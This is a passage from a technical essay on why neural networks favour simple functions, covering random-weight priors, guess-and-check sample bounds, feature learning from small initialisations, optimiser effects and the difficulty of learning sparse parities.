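The smallest case, a single neuron with two inputs, can be worked out by hand. Each input is 0 or 1, and the neuron outputs "yes" if the weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant is positive. If the two weights and the constant are uniform between −1 and 1, integrating over the cube of possible settings gives probabilities of 13/48 each for "always yes" and "always no", 2/48 for OR, 1/48 for AND, and zero for XOR, which no single neuron can compute. The two constant functions, out of 16 possible functions, therefore take up more than half of the settings.

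Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, estimated P(f) for a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and two hidden layers of 40 neurons by drawing its weights at random 100 million times. Some functions appeared many times, and these had low Lempel–Ziv complexity. If all 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. They also trained the network to reproduce 1,000 functions picked at random, and it succeeded every time, so it could compute complex functions too.

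The results fitted a bound that earlier work had derived for many kinds of input-output maps,

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the estimated complexity of f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. For this network, a was about 0.38 and b about 0.

Mingard and colleagues show that a typical random draw can be complex despite a strong preference for simple functions, if P(f) doesn't fall steeply enough with complexity. The number of functions with a complexity of K bits grows like 2^K. If P(f) falls like 2^(−K), the two cancel, and every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If P(f) falls only like 2^(−0.8K), a particular 100-bit function is still 2⁶⁴ times less likely than a particular 20-bit one. But there are about 2⁸⁰ times as many 100-bit functions, so a random draw is about 65,000 times as likely to produce a 100-bit function as a 20-bit one.

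### How the architecture sets the preference

Mingard and colleagues tested whether this prior affects what a trained network learns by changing the prior while keeping the task the same. They used tanh networks with ten hidden layers and varied the standard deviation σ of the random weights. At large σ, these networks enter a chaotic regime, in which small differences between two inputs grow from layer to layer.

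At σ = 1, every level of complexity had about the same total probability. At σ = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but most draws were complex. The difference persisted after training. When fitted to 64 of the 128 possible inputs, the chaotic networks made many more errors on simple targets, while both kinds of network did badly on very complex ones. In another test, with 100 labelled inputs, every solution among 10,000 samples from the chaotic networks had a Lempel–Ziv complexity of about 70 or more, while every solution sampled from the σ = 1 networks had a complexity of about 70 or less.

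Tanh networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 also became less accurate as σ or the number of layers grew. For these larger problems, the prior can only be estimated roughly, from how densely the boundaries between classes are packed.

With ReLU, by contrast, σ hardly changes the prior. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) found the same for networks with continuous inputs. They drew random weights, evaluated each network on a grid of points, and measured the frequencies in the outputs, the degree of the polynomials needed to reproduce them, and how far a Lempel–Ziv algorithm could compress them. ReLU networks had low complexity by all three measures, at any depth and weight size. With tanh, sine or Gaussian nonlinearities, complexity rose steeply with both depth and weight size.

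Layer normalisation and residual connections, two standard components of modern networks, lowered complexity. Multiplying internal signals together raised it, and width made no difference. When Teney and colleagues changed the nonlinearity of an untrained GPT-2 or the size of its activations, the complexity of the short token sequences it generated changed in much the same way.

They also built a network that computes a weighted sum of sine waves, with every frequency starting at equal weight. Its random functions looked like white noise, and after training it was practically useless. Neural networks are therefore not all biased toward simple functions, and ReLU may be popular partly because researchers kept what worked.

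These experiments support the part of Hebbar's claim about smoothness better than a preference for short rules. Frequency and compressibility agreed closely in the random networks, but a random draw almost never produces a function such as parity, which has high frequency but a short program.

### Drawing networks until one fits

We can learn more about sharp rules from a theorem than from sampling. In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) analyse a procedure called guess and check, which draws all the weights at random, tests the network on the n training examples, and repeats until a network gets every label right.

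Assume that some network, the teacher, produced the labels, and let P* be the probability that one random draw computes the same function as the teacher. Then the accepted network has an error rate below ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

n > [ln(1/P*) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε.

We can fix the list of draws before seeing any data. A network that matches the teacher very probably appears within a few times 1/P* draws, and the procedure stops by then. It therefore in effect chooses from a list of about 1/P* networks. A network with an error rate above ε passes all n tests with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−εn). The expected number of such networks on the list that pass is therefore at most about e^(−εn)/P*, which is small once εn is well above ln(1/P*).

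P* isn't too small, even though the student (the network whose weights we draw) has far more weights than the teacher, because many settings of the student's weights compute the same function. Buzaglo and colleagues illustrate this with a computer that reads a long string of random bits but ignores everything after the first "END" marker. If a program takes 20 bits including the marker, every string that begins with those 20 bits runs it, so its probability is at least 2⁻²⁰, however long the strings are. Similarly, if a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the network's output.

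For this to happen with positive probability, exact zeros must be possible. Buzaglo and colleagues therefore assume that each weight takes one of Q values, including zero, all equally likely. Take a teacher with N* neurons in its single hidden layer and a student with N. To copy the teacher, N* of the student's neurons need the teacher's dN* incoming weights and N* constants. The output neuron needs the right N* weights, zeros for the other N − N* neurons, and the right constant. That fixes dN* + N* + N + 1 values, so

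ln(1/P*) ≤ (dN* + N* + N + 1) ln Q.

The parity of four inputs out of 35 makes a good test, since a fixed-feature network needs at least 26,180 examples to recover half of it. Let s be the sum of the four inputs. The function

1 − ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s) + 2 ReLU(s − 2) + 2 ReLU(−s − 2)

equals 1 when s is −4, 0 or 4, and −1 when s is −2 or 2, which is exactly the parity. So the teacher needs only four hidden neurons, and all its weights are whole numbers from −2 to 2, which makes Q = 5. The table applies the bound to students of several widths, for an error rate of 5% and a 5% risk of failure. The last column gives what a standard bound requires if one counts every weight in the student and ignores redundancy.

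| Student width N | Values that must match | Examples, guess and check | Examples, counting every weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 155 | 5,200 | 12,000 |
| 100 | 245 | 8,100 | 120,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,145 | 37,000 | 1.2 million |
| 10,000 | 10,145 | 330,000 | 12 million |

At width 100, guess and check provably learns this sharp rule to 95% accuracy from about 8,100 examples, fewer than a fixed-feature network needs to halve its squared error. But it could take as many as 10¹⁷¹ draws, so nobody could run it.

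Each extra neuron in the student adds one weight that has to be zero, and at a width of 10,000 these zeros account for almost the whole requirement. Deeper networks need more zeros, because every weight from a surplus neuron to a teacher neuron in the next layer has to be zero. With ten teacher neurons in each of two neighbouring layers and a student width of 1,000, that takes nearly 10,000 zeros. If each neuron has its own scaling factor, as in some common architectures, a single zero switches a neuron off, and the number of zeros needed grows only in proportion to the width.

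All of these are upper limits on the number of examples. They are based on one way of matching the teacher, and a wide student might match it in others. For image classifiers, nobody knows how small a teacher could be. Buzaglo and colleagues worked backwards from the size of ImageNet and the 30% error rate of ResNet-18, a standard classifier. They found that their bound would explain that error rate if a teacher with about 241,000 weights existed, but they could not check whether one does.

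### What changes at infinite width

If the student's output weights are Gaussian with variance 1/N, none is exactly zero, so no neuron switches off. The output is a sum of N independent terms, so by the central limit theorem the joint distribution of the outputs at any set of inputs approaches a Gaussian as N grows. In this limit the student is a Gaussian process. Its covariance at two inputs is the average product of the neurons' activations there, which is also the part of the neural tangent kernel that comes from the output weights.

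Let k(x) and G hold these covariances, in the same arrangement as the similarities in the kernel regression formula, and let f_S be the list of random outputs at the training inputs. The difference

f(x) − k(x)ᵀG⁻¹f_S

is uncorrelated with f_S, and for jointly Gaussian variables this makes it independent of f_S. It therefore still has mean zero if we keep only the networks whose outputs equal the labels y. The average of these networks is k(x)ᵀG⁻¹y. Gradient descent reaches the same function if it trains only the output weights, starting from zero. If we keep every network whose outputs merely have the right signs, the formula still holds, with the average outputs of the accepted networks in place of y.

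In the infinite-width limit, a single accepted network is the kernel solution plus the same kind of random remainder that a network's starting output leaves after training. Drawing one network instead of averaging many therefore gives a noisier version of the ensemble-like solution rather than a short rule.

How much this costs can be calculated in Hebbar's toy model (again, the calculation is original). If infinitely many features each get an independent Gaussian weight, the output at x is

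√p · z · r(x) + noise,

where r(x) is the right answer, z is a standard Gaussian number drawn once for the whole network, and the noise has variance 1 − p and is independent at each input. A network can fit the labels because its noise happens to agree with them or because z is unusually large, and only a large z helps on new inputs. For a 20-bit rule, the accepted networks classify about 50.03% of new inputs correctly after 1,000 examples, 69% after about a million, and 93% after ten million. Drawing single features until one fits gave an even chance of finding the rule after only 20 examples.

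The two procedures use the same features and the same kind of random search, but one draws a single feature and the other draws a sum of infinitely many. A narrow network lies between them. It can be close to a single rule because it has few other neurons whose contributions must be small.

This contrast depends on the variance of the output weights. With the mean-field scaling that Vaintrob and Hänni studied, features can adapt even in an infinitely wide Bayesian network.

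Width alone doesn't remove the simplicity that Mingard and colleagues measured. When they trained their small networks with squared error, the learned functions closely matched those of the corresponding Gaussian process. A Gaussian process can favour functions that are simple by the Lempel–Ziv measure and still need a huge number of examples to learn a sparse parity, so the Boolean experiments don't contradict Hebbar's claim.

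### Probable functions and short descriptions

People have argued online over whether the prior resembles Solomonoff's. The upper bound on P(f) from Valle Pérez and colleagues implies that complex functions are rare, so a function that turns up often must be simple. But the bound allows some simple functions to be rare too. Solomonoff's weights guarantee that every simple function turns up often, which is why his scheme needs only about K labels.

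Valle Pérez and colleagues cite evidence that probabilities tend to lie close to the upper bound. However, this evidence comes from functions that random draws produce, so it would not include simple functions that almost never appear.

One such function copies d inputs to d outputs. A very short program can do this however large d is, but a network has to get on the order of d² connections right. Equally simple functions can also differ in likelihood. AND and OR are mirror images of each other, yet OR was twice as likely in the single-neuron example. Coding the inputs as −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1 removes this difference, so it came from the input coding.

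The argument of Buzaglo and colleagues does give a lower bound on P(f), but the bound depends on how many weights must have the right values for a network to compute f. By that measure, the parity of four inputs is fairly simple for a student with 100 neurons and much less so for one with 10,000, although its shortest program is the same in both cases. Simplicity in this sense depends on the architecture, and only some ways of shortening a function's description make it simpler.

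### Whether the architecture or gradient descent does the work

Chiang and colleagues tried guess and check in 2023 and argued that good generalisation doesn't require gradient descent. According to Buzaglo and colleagues, networks found by guessing in these small experiments did as well on new examples as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of examples. The method becomes impractical beyond a few dozen training examples, so the comparison is only weak evidence about larger tasks.

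Chiang and colleagues attributed their result to the shape of the loss landscape. Teney and colleagues argue that the loss function hardly matters. They could reproduce the result with squared error in place of the usual classification loss, but not with their network of sine waves. They argue that bad solutions with a low loss exist, but that sampling an ordinary network's weights uniformly rarely finds them. When they started gradient descent from weights that compute a complex function, in an architecture that favours simple ones, training did not end at a complex function. This is evidence against the idea that the trained function is simple only because the starting function was.

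Mingard and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that gradient descent behaves like random sampling. They predicted how complex the learned functions would be by multiplying the prior by the chance that functions of each complexity fit a training set. The prediction captured the main trends in networks trained with a variant of SGD, for three targets, several training set sizes, and both σ = 1 and σ = 8. The number of training steps needed to fit the data grew roughly linearly with the target's complexity, as Valle Pérez and colleagues had found, whereas the number of random draws needed would grow exponentially. Training may therefore reach a similar mix of functions far more efficiently than random sampling.

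One objection is that sampling can't explain feature learning in very wide networks. In the Gaussian process limit, freezing the hidden layers at random values and drawing only the output weights gives the same distribution of accepted networks. Pretrained features would then be no better than random ones, but in practice they are better. A defender of the sampling account can answer that real networks are too narrow for this limit to apply, and that in a narrow network, requiring a fit to the data also selects unusual hidden neurons, such as the four in the parity teacher. Mingard and colleagues think the prior mostly explains why large networks generalise at all, but they expect feature learning to matter for what makes one network better than another.

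In CIFAR-10 experiments by Das and colleagues, the test accuracy of networks trained with SGD at a low learning rate depended heavily on the starting scale. With the same data, learning rate and number of passes, Adam reduced the spread in accuracy across starting scales from 26.5 percentage points to 4.3, without any weight decay. Raising SGD's learning rate a hundredfold also reduced the spread, to 8.1 points, and raising it tenfold while adding a penalty on the squared weights reduced it to 0.3.

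Das and colleagues conclude that the bias of a trained network is the prior as modified by the whole training procedure. Their results may count against the sampling account more strongly than this conclusion suggests. The networks use batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network to a standard size, so the scale of the weights before it should cancel out. The untrained networks should then have nearly the same prior over functions at every starting scale. A learner that samples from this prior would reach nearly the same accuracy at every scale, but SGD at a low learning rate reached noticeably different accuracies.

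A likely reason is the size of the steps relative to the weights. The largest weight scale in the experiment is 25 times the smallest. When the scale of the weights cancels out, making them 25 times larger makes the gradient 25 times smaller, so each early step changes the direction of the weights about 625 times less. This brings training closer to the fixed-feature regime.

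## How moving features concentrate a solution on few directions

The scale of the starting weights also affects the kind of function training finds. With large starting weights, training stays in the fixed-feature regime. With small ones, the features that help most can grow to many times their original size while the others stay near zero.

### Weights that grow in proportion to their size

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analyse this in a model called a diagonal linear network. It predicts with a weighted sum of N fixed features, as Hebbar's toy model does, but training adjusts two numbers per feature, gᵢ and hᵢ, and the weight on the feature is

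wᵢ = gᵢ² − hᵢ².

The squares represent two layers, in which an incoming weight multiplies an outgoing weight of the same size. All the numbers start at α, so every wᵢ starts at zero. The model can express the same functions as ordinary linear regression.

Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the chain rule gives

dwᵢ/dt = −4√(wᵢ² + 4α⁴) · ∂L/∂wᵢ.

In ordinary regression the factor in front of the gradient is constant. Here it is about 8α² while |wᵢ| is much smaller than α², and about 4|wᵢ| once |wᵢ| is much larger. The weight then grows at a rate proportional to its size, so small early differences between weights become large.

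Solving the equation gives wᵢ = 2α² sinh(a·fᵢ), where fᵢ lists the feature's values on the n training examples and the n numbers in a are the same for every feature. Ordinary regression gives wᵢ = a·fᵢ. The hyperbolic sine is close to its argument when the argument is small and grows exponentially when it is large, so the new formula exaggerates differences between features. Woodworth and colleagues prove that if training reaches zero error, these are the weights that minimise

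Q(w) = α² Σᵢ q(wᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2),

among all weights that fit the data. For small z, q(z) is about z²/4, so a large α leads to the L2 minimum-norm solution. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| log|z|. As α goes to zero the logarithm becomes nearly the same for every weight, and the solution approaches the L1 minimum norm.

### Two features and one example

Suppose there is one training example, with label 1. Feature A equals 1 on this example and feature B equals ½, so to fit the label, the weights must satisfy w_A + ½w_B = 1. The values in the table come from the formula for wᵢ.

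| Starting size α | Weight on A | Weight on B | Share of the fit from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large (L2) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 19.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 4.8% |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| towards 0 (L1) | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The L1 limit is much harder to reach when the two features are nearly equally good. If B has the value 0.9 instead of ½, it still supplies about 27% of the fit at α = 0.01, and reducing its share to 1% requires an α of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Woodworth and colleagues prove more generally that a moderately large α is enough to come close to the L2 solution, but that for some problems α has to be exponentially small to come close to the L1 solution. Starting that close to zero is impractical because zero is a saddle point (a place where the gradient vanishes although the loss could still fall), and training takes longer to leave it the closer it starts.

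In deeper networks, α does not need to be as small. With three layers, wᵢ becomes a difference of cubes, and by the paper's formula for that case, an α of about 0.03 is enough to reduce B's share to 1% in the harder example. The limits do not change with depth.

The starting sizes of individual features matter only near the L2 end, where α is large. There, the penalty divides each squared weight by the square of that feature's starting size, so it favours features that start large. The L1 limit is the same for any starting sizes. The further training moves from its starting point, the less these initial differences affect the solution.

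### The toy model with a small start

The same equations show what happens to Hebbar's 2^C requirement when the weights start small. (The calculation is original.) Take his features, a share p of which match every label, and let N be very large. By symmetry each example pulls equally hard, so a·fᵢ equals c(fᵢ·y) for a single number c. Averaging over the random features, the perfect ones supply a share

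s = p sinh(cn) / [p sinh(cn) + (1 − p) tanh(c) coshⁿ(c)]

of the fit. The requirement that the predictions equal the labels fixes c, because 2Nα² times the expression in square brackets has to equal 1. If Nα² is large, c is small and s reduces to the toy model's pn/(pn + 1 − p). If Nα² is tiny, c is large and s becomes the share that L1 gives when qualifying features share equally. For a 20-bit rule and 1,000 examples:

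| Nα² | Share of the fit from perfect features |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 1 | 97% |

The share passes one half at Nα² ≈ 24. With a large initialization, reaching one half would take about a million examples, so even a moderately small initialization removes most of the exponential requirement.

Because the result depends on Nα², widening the model at a fixed α pushes the solution back towards the L2 solution. To prevent this, α² must shrink like 1/N, as it does in mean-field scaling. Woodworth and colleagues find the same effect when they give each feature m hidden units with random weights instead of one matched pair. If the starting output has size σ, whether training finds the L1 or L2 solution depends on σ√m. An untrained output of ordinary size therefore leads to the L2 solution when m is large, while mean-field scaling, where σ is about 1/√m, leads to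 a solution between the two. Their theorem covers only simple measurements that do not interfere with one another, but they saw the same pattern when training a network to fill in the missing entries of a low-rank matrix.

In experiments with deep nonlinear networks, standard initialisations were right at the edge of the fixed-feature regime, so it is hard to say in advance which limit describes a given network.

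With a classification loss, the length of training also matters. The weights keep growing after every example is classified correctly, so any starting scale eventually becomes small by comparison. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020) show in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* that the outcome depends on the starting scale relative to how low the training loss has become. They also warn that some of the limiting behaviour appears only at "ridiculous training accuracies".

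### Fixed and movable neurons

A diagonal network can rescale its features but cannot turn them into different ones. In a network with one hidden layer, a neuron's input weight vector can also rotate, so training can put weight on any direction in the input space, even if no neuron started there.

The network is a weighted sum of neurons φ(θ·x), where each θ is a direction. If the directions stay at their random starting values, the fit has the smallest average squared weight over those directions. If they can move, the natural counterpart is the fit with the smallest total absolute weight over all possible directions. De Dios and Bruna (2020), in *On Sparsity in Overparametrised Shallow ReLU Networks*, call this smallest total the variation norm and trace it to Bach (2017).

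The two norms differ greatly for a target that consists of a single neuron, whose variation norm is 1. A network with fixed directions almost surely has no neuron pointing in exactly the target's direction. In 35 dimensions, only about one random direction in 220 billion lies within 30 degrees of it. If the network put all its weight on neurons that close, the average squared weight would be about 220 billion. The minimum-norm fit avoids such large weights by combining neurons from all directions. De Dios and Bruna note that every function with a finite fixed-feature norm also has a finite variation norm, and that the variation norm works much better for rough functions that depend on a few hidden directions.

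However wide the network is, some interpolating solution of smallest variation norm uses at most n neurons, where n is the number of training examples. With a million examples, that still allows a million neurons. Moving features can therefore produce a solution that is sparser than one from fixed features but still too complex to write down briefly.

Without a penalty, whether gradient descent finds the solution of smallest variation norm depends on the loss. For the logistic loss, Chizat and Bach showed in 2020 that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer separates the classes by the largest possible margin for a given variation norm, provided that training converges. For squared error, de Dios and Bruna point out that the result of training usually depends on the starting weights, so whether it has the smallest norm depends on their scale, as in the diagonal network. Petrini,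 Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022), in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, confirmed numerically that small starting weights also give solutions with about order n active neurons when there is no penalty.

### Learning one direction at a time

When training starts from small weights, the loss often falls in steps, with long plateaus between short drops. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain the plateaus by examining how narrow networks are embedded in wide ones.

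A wider network can compute the same function as the best network with a single hidden neuron, either by splitting that neuron's outgoing weight among several copies or by leaving all its other neurons at zero. The gradient is still zero, but the wider network could do better by using another neuron, so the point is usually a saddle. Zhang and colleagues also show that two neurons with equal weights receive equal gradients and stay equal, and that ReLU neurons with proportional weights stay proportional. A wide network that starts in such an arrangement trains exactly like a narrower one.

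The remaining question is why training from random weights should come near these arrangements. In a linear network with one hidden layer, it does so because some directions in the data grow faster than others. Let λ be the strength of a direction, meaning how strongly the labels correlate with the inputs along it, and let u be how much of it the network has learned. With suitably simple data and aligned starting weights, a classic result by Saxe and colleagues gives

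du/dt = u(λ − u).

While u is small, it grows like e^(λt). Suppose one direction has λ = 2, another has λ = 1, and both start at u = 10⁻⁶. When the network has learned half of the strong direction, it has learned only about 0.14% of the weak one, so it behaves like a network with one neuron. If both start at 0.1, the network has learned a third of the weak direction by then, and no clear steps appear.

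Stepwise learning concentrates the solution because the network adds directions only until it fits the data, and those it doesn't need stay near zero. If fitting the labels takes a thousand directions, small initial weights only determine the order in which the network learns them.

In some architectures, training separates neurons instead of directions. If a neuron's output is quadratic in its incoming weights, its weights grow faster than exponentially, roughly like dw/dt = w². If two neurons start at 0.001 and 0.0009, the second is still below 0.01 when the first reaches 1. Linear self-attention, a simplified form of the attention layer in transformers, behaves this way, so it learns one attention head after another. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure simplicity by the number of units in use, which is the rank in linear networks, the number of kinks in ReLU networks, and the number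 of heads in attention models.

For deep nonlinear networks, theory mostly covers the first step. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, prove that along the fastest way out of the first saddle, one direction dominates the deeper layers. In layer 16, for example, it is at least twice as strong as any other direction. Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, show that near later saddles of a certain kind, the neurons that are still small first settle on a direction while staying small. They saw networks then move to another saddle, but say nobody has proved this for the whole course of training in deep networks.

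In *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, Rawal and DeWeese (2026) calculate how long the first pause lasts. If r layers start at a small scale ε and the others at ordinary size, the length of the pause does not depend on ε for r = 1, grows like log(1/ε) for r = 2, and grows like 1/ε^(r−2) for larger r. With four small layers, starting them ten times smaller makes the pause about a hundred times longer. They also find that networks with a single output do not always learn one feature at a time. Several features of the target can leave the first saddle together, in proportions that the data determine in advance.

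Their theory requires the labels to have some linear correlation with the inputs. XOR and other sparse parities of two or more inputs have none when the inputs are evenly distributed, so the growth rate in this calculation is zero for these targets. Small starting weights let a network concentrate on a few directions, but finding the right ones also requires a signal from the data.

### How the optimiser changes the outcome

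Weight decay makes the starting scale less important. In the diagonal network it acts as an L1 penalty on the feature weights, much as it penalises absolute changes in slope when the input is a single number. It keeps acting after the network has fitted the data, so the solution can become concentrated late in training, as in some cases of grokking.

Adding random errors to the labels at every step can have a similar effect without any penalty. Once the network fits the true labels, each false label pushes the weights along the gradient of the output. The pushes are larger where that gradient is larger, so over time the weights drift towards solutions with a small average squared gradient. Blanc and colleagues established this drift, and de Dios and Bruna show that for a ReLU network with one hidden layer it acts like a weighted variation norm, whose minimisers again use a finite number of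 neurons. Noise added to the weights instead favours a smooth spread of neurons over many directions, so not all noise makes solutions sparse.

Large steps also rule out solutions with large gradients. With the loss ½(f − y)² and one example, gradient descent can settle on a solution only if the step size times the squared gradient of the output is below 2. In the two-feature example, the squared gradient is 4 if A alone fits the label and 2 if B alone does, so a step size of 0.6 can settle on B but not on A. Label noise also favours B, while a small start with tiny steps leads to A. All three conditions therefore favour a single feature here, but not the same one. This may partly explain why the learning rate changed the results of Das and colleagues so much, although their deep image classifiers are very different from this example.

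Muon is a recent optimiser that rescales each update to a weight matrix so that all directions in the update have the same strength. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, note that it trains faster than older optimisers and that the developers of DeepSeek-V4 used it. In linear networks, the simplest setting, a simplified Muon learns all directions at the same speed rather than stepwise, so it finishes the weak ones first.

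One experiment tested the consequences on a task with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, all expressing the same mapping from four numbers to four vectors. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations. SGD found the shared mapping and got the other 35 right, with a hidden layer that used about four directions. The simplified Muon fitted the training combinations just as well but failed on the rest, and its hidden layer used many more directions. In a small transformer, SGD also extrapolated to unseen but related data, while Muon did not.

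But learning the strongest direction first can also be a disadvantage. Dragutinović and colleagues trained networks on pictures of digits with an added pixel that gave away the class, then tested them on pictures without it. Networks trained with SGD did better than those trained with Muon when the added pixel was faint, but worse when it was bright.

Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) argue in *From Parallel to Sequential* that small batches make Muon learn stronger directions first again. With the full training set, Muon uses only the sign of the gradient along each direction. With a small batch, noise sometimes flips that sign, but less often when the true gradient is large. The average update is then roughly proportional to the gradient, at least when the noise is strong, so stronger directions grow faster. Their formulas give the following comparison for the two directions with λ = 2 and λ =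 1.

| Training of a two-layer linear network | Progress on the weak direction when the strong one is half learned |
|---|---|
| Gradient flow, starting at 10⁻⁶ | 0.14% |
| Gradient flow, starting at 0.1 | 33% |
| Muon without momentum, full batch | 100% |
| Muon without momentum, strong small-batch noise | 31% |

In this model, the noise restores the order but hardly any of the long pauses. Jacobs and Burkholz acknowledge this and suspect their noise model is too simple because it treats all directions alike, whereas real batches disturb only a few. More layers also sharpen the separation. For diagonal networks with L layers and initial weights approaching zero, they find that noisy Muon favours a small sum of |wᵢ|^(1+1/L), whereas gradient flow favours a small L1 norm. With two layers, the exponent is 1.5, and feature B in the two-feature example would supply 11% of the fit, about halfway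 between its shares under L1 and L2.

In their experiments on vision transformers and language models, smaller batches led to representations that used fewer directions. This fits the theory, though batch size also affects training in other ways. The failure on the 49 combinations is a reason for caution, because Dragutinović and colleagues trained with batches there, and any noise from the batches was not enough to recover the shared mapping.

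### When concentration helps and when it hurts

A small XOR experiment shows what concentration can add on inputs outside the training data. Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino (2025), in *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds*, gave networks two angles, each encoded by its cosine and sine. The label was whether exactly one angle lay in the first half of its circle. It depends only on the signs of the two sines and changes abruptly where either sine crosses zero.

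In one experiment, networks with 100 hidden neurons started from either small or large weights and trained on data that left out a square region of angles. Only the networks with small starting weights gave the right answers in the missing region. Their incoming weights had almost eliminated the cosines, leaving the same two directions that a network with four hidden neurons had found. The networks with large starting weights still projected all four inputs in nearly random directions.

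Dropping the cosines explains the success fairly directly. An angle and its mirror image, such as 30° and 150°, have the same sine and opposite cosines. A network that ignores the cosine must give both angles the same answer, so what it learns at one carries over to the other. This isn't guaranteed if the network still uses the cosine. The result is good evidence that moving features can extend a sharp rule beyond the training data, but the two useful directions were easy to find with only four inputs.

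A similar advantage appears in linear regression when only a few of the inputs, r out of N, affect the label. Woodworth and colleagues note that the L1 solution then needs on the order of r log N examples, compared with about N for the L2 solution. In both this task and the XOR task, the label depends on only a few input directions.

Petrini and colleagues studied the opposite case, a target that varies smoothly in every direction. They drew random functions on a sphere in d dimensions, with no preferred direction, and worked out how the squared error falls with n. For the smoothest targets, it falls like n^(−β), with

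β = 2 + 2/(d − 1) for the neural tangent kernel,

β = 1 + 3/(d − 1) for the solution with movable features.

In five dimensions, using ten times as many examples cuts the error by a factor of about 316 with the kernel but only 56 with movable features. For sufficiently rough targets, the error falls at the same rate with both. The derivation isn't fully rigorous, but simulations supported it.

A concentrated ReLU solution has at most n neurons, and the function bends sharply where each one switches on. Representing a smooth target well takes a continuous spread of neurons whose bends combine into a smooth function. The kernel provides this spread automatically, which helps it learn smooth targets even though the same property made it slow to learn a sparse parity.

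The same thing seems to happen with real pictures. Petrini and colleagues found that fully connected networks trained on standard image datasets had lower test errors with fixed features than with moving ones. Stretching or bending a picture slightly hardly changes its class, and the predictions of the fixed-feature networks also changed less under such deformations than those of the moving-feature networks. They consider this a plausible cause of the difference in accuracy, since earlier work had found that stability under deformation correlates strongly with accuracy across architectures. However, learning features improves accuracy in modern image architectures, so the result does not carry over to image recognition in general.

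## What data lets gradient descent find a sharp rule

Even a network whose features can change during training finds the right directions only if the gradient differs between the inputs that matter and those that don't. This difference is very small for sparse parity, a short but sharp rule that multiplies k chosen inputs out of d. If all inputs are independent random signs, knowing only some of the k inputs gives no information about the label.

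### Why gradients carry little signal about parity

Suppose the label is the product of four out of 35 inputs, and we guess three of the four correctly. The product of our four guesses matches the label on exactly half of all possible examples, just as it would if we had two, one or none right. A learner that relied on accuracy alone would therefore have to search through all 52,360 sets of four.

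The gradient does contain a trace of partial credit. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, show this for a single ReLU neuron with the loss −y·ReLU(w·x), which falls as the output agrees better with the label y. Let s(x) be 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is not. The gradient for the weight on input i is then

∂L/∂wᵢ = −average of y·xᵢ·s(x).

If xᵢ is one of the four relevant inputs, it cancels out of the product because xᵢ² = 1, so y·xᵢ is the parity of the other three. For any other input, y·xᵢ is a parity of five inputs. The gradient therefore depends on how strongly s(x) correlates with a parity of three inputs for relevant weights, and of five for irrelevant ones. If all weights start at 1, the neuron switches on when most inputs are positive, so we can use the exact formula for the correlation between a majority vote and a parity. The gradient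 is then about 0.0021 for the four relevant weights and 0.0002 for the other 31.

A training set gives only an estimate of these averages. Each example contributes +1, −1 or 0, so it takes about 120,000 examples to reduce the random error to the size of the larger gradient. In general, the number of examples needed grows like d^(k−1).

A better architecture cannot remove the difficulty altogether. Barak and colleagues cite a lower bound for algorithms that see the data only through noisy averages, including gradient descent with a constant level of noise. These algorithms need on the order of d^k queries to find a parity of k of the d inputs, even though about 16 examples contain enough information to identify a set of four. If the labels have no noise, Gaussian elimination can find the set from about d examples by treating the labels as linear equations.

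### Hidden progress on small parities

Barak and colleagues trained 15 kinds of network on parities of k inputs out of 10, 20 or 30, where k was two, three or four. Eight were single neurons with unusual nonlinearities, such as a sine wave. Six had 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons, half of them with ReLUs and half with a polynomial nonlinearity. The last multiplied k weighted sums of the inputs. Every network saw new examples at each step, so none could succeed by memorising. For every combination of task, batch size, loss and starting distribution they tried, at least one learning rate led to perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. Transformers also learned the parities, but only with the Adam optimiser and batches of 16 or more.

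These networks must have changed their features. A network with ten neurons and 30 inputs has about 320 weights, while there are 27,405 parities of four of those inputs. Barak and colleagues prove that so few fixed features cannot fit every such parity unless the weights on them are very large.

The number of steps grew roughly as d raised to a power proportional to k, although the power increased for larger d. Accuracy stayed near 50% for most of training, then rose abruptly. Several observations count against the idea that training searches at random until it happens on the right inputs, which this pattern could suggest. None of a million runs succeeded unusually early, as some would under random search. The time to success depended mostly on the starting weights and hardly on which examples the network saw. If each neuron were a separate attempt, increasing the width to three million neurons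 would have brought a corresponding speed-up, but it did not.

The weights on the relevant inputs grew steadily throughout the plateau. A simplified network, also due to Barak and colleagues, shows why accuracy hides this. It divides the inputs into k groups, takes a weighted sum of each group, and multiplies the sums. The target contains one input from each group. With the same loss as above and all weights starting at 1, the irrelevant weights stay where they are, and each relevant weight w follows

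dw/dt = w^(k−1).

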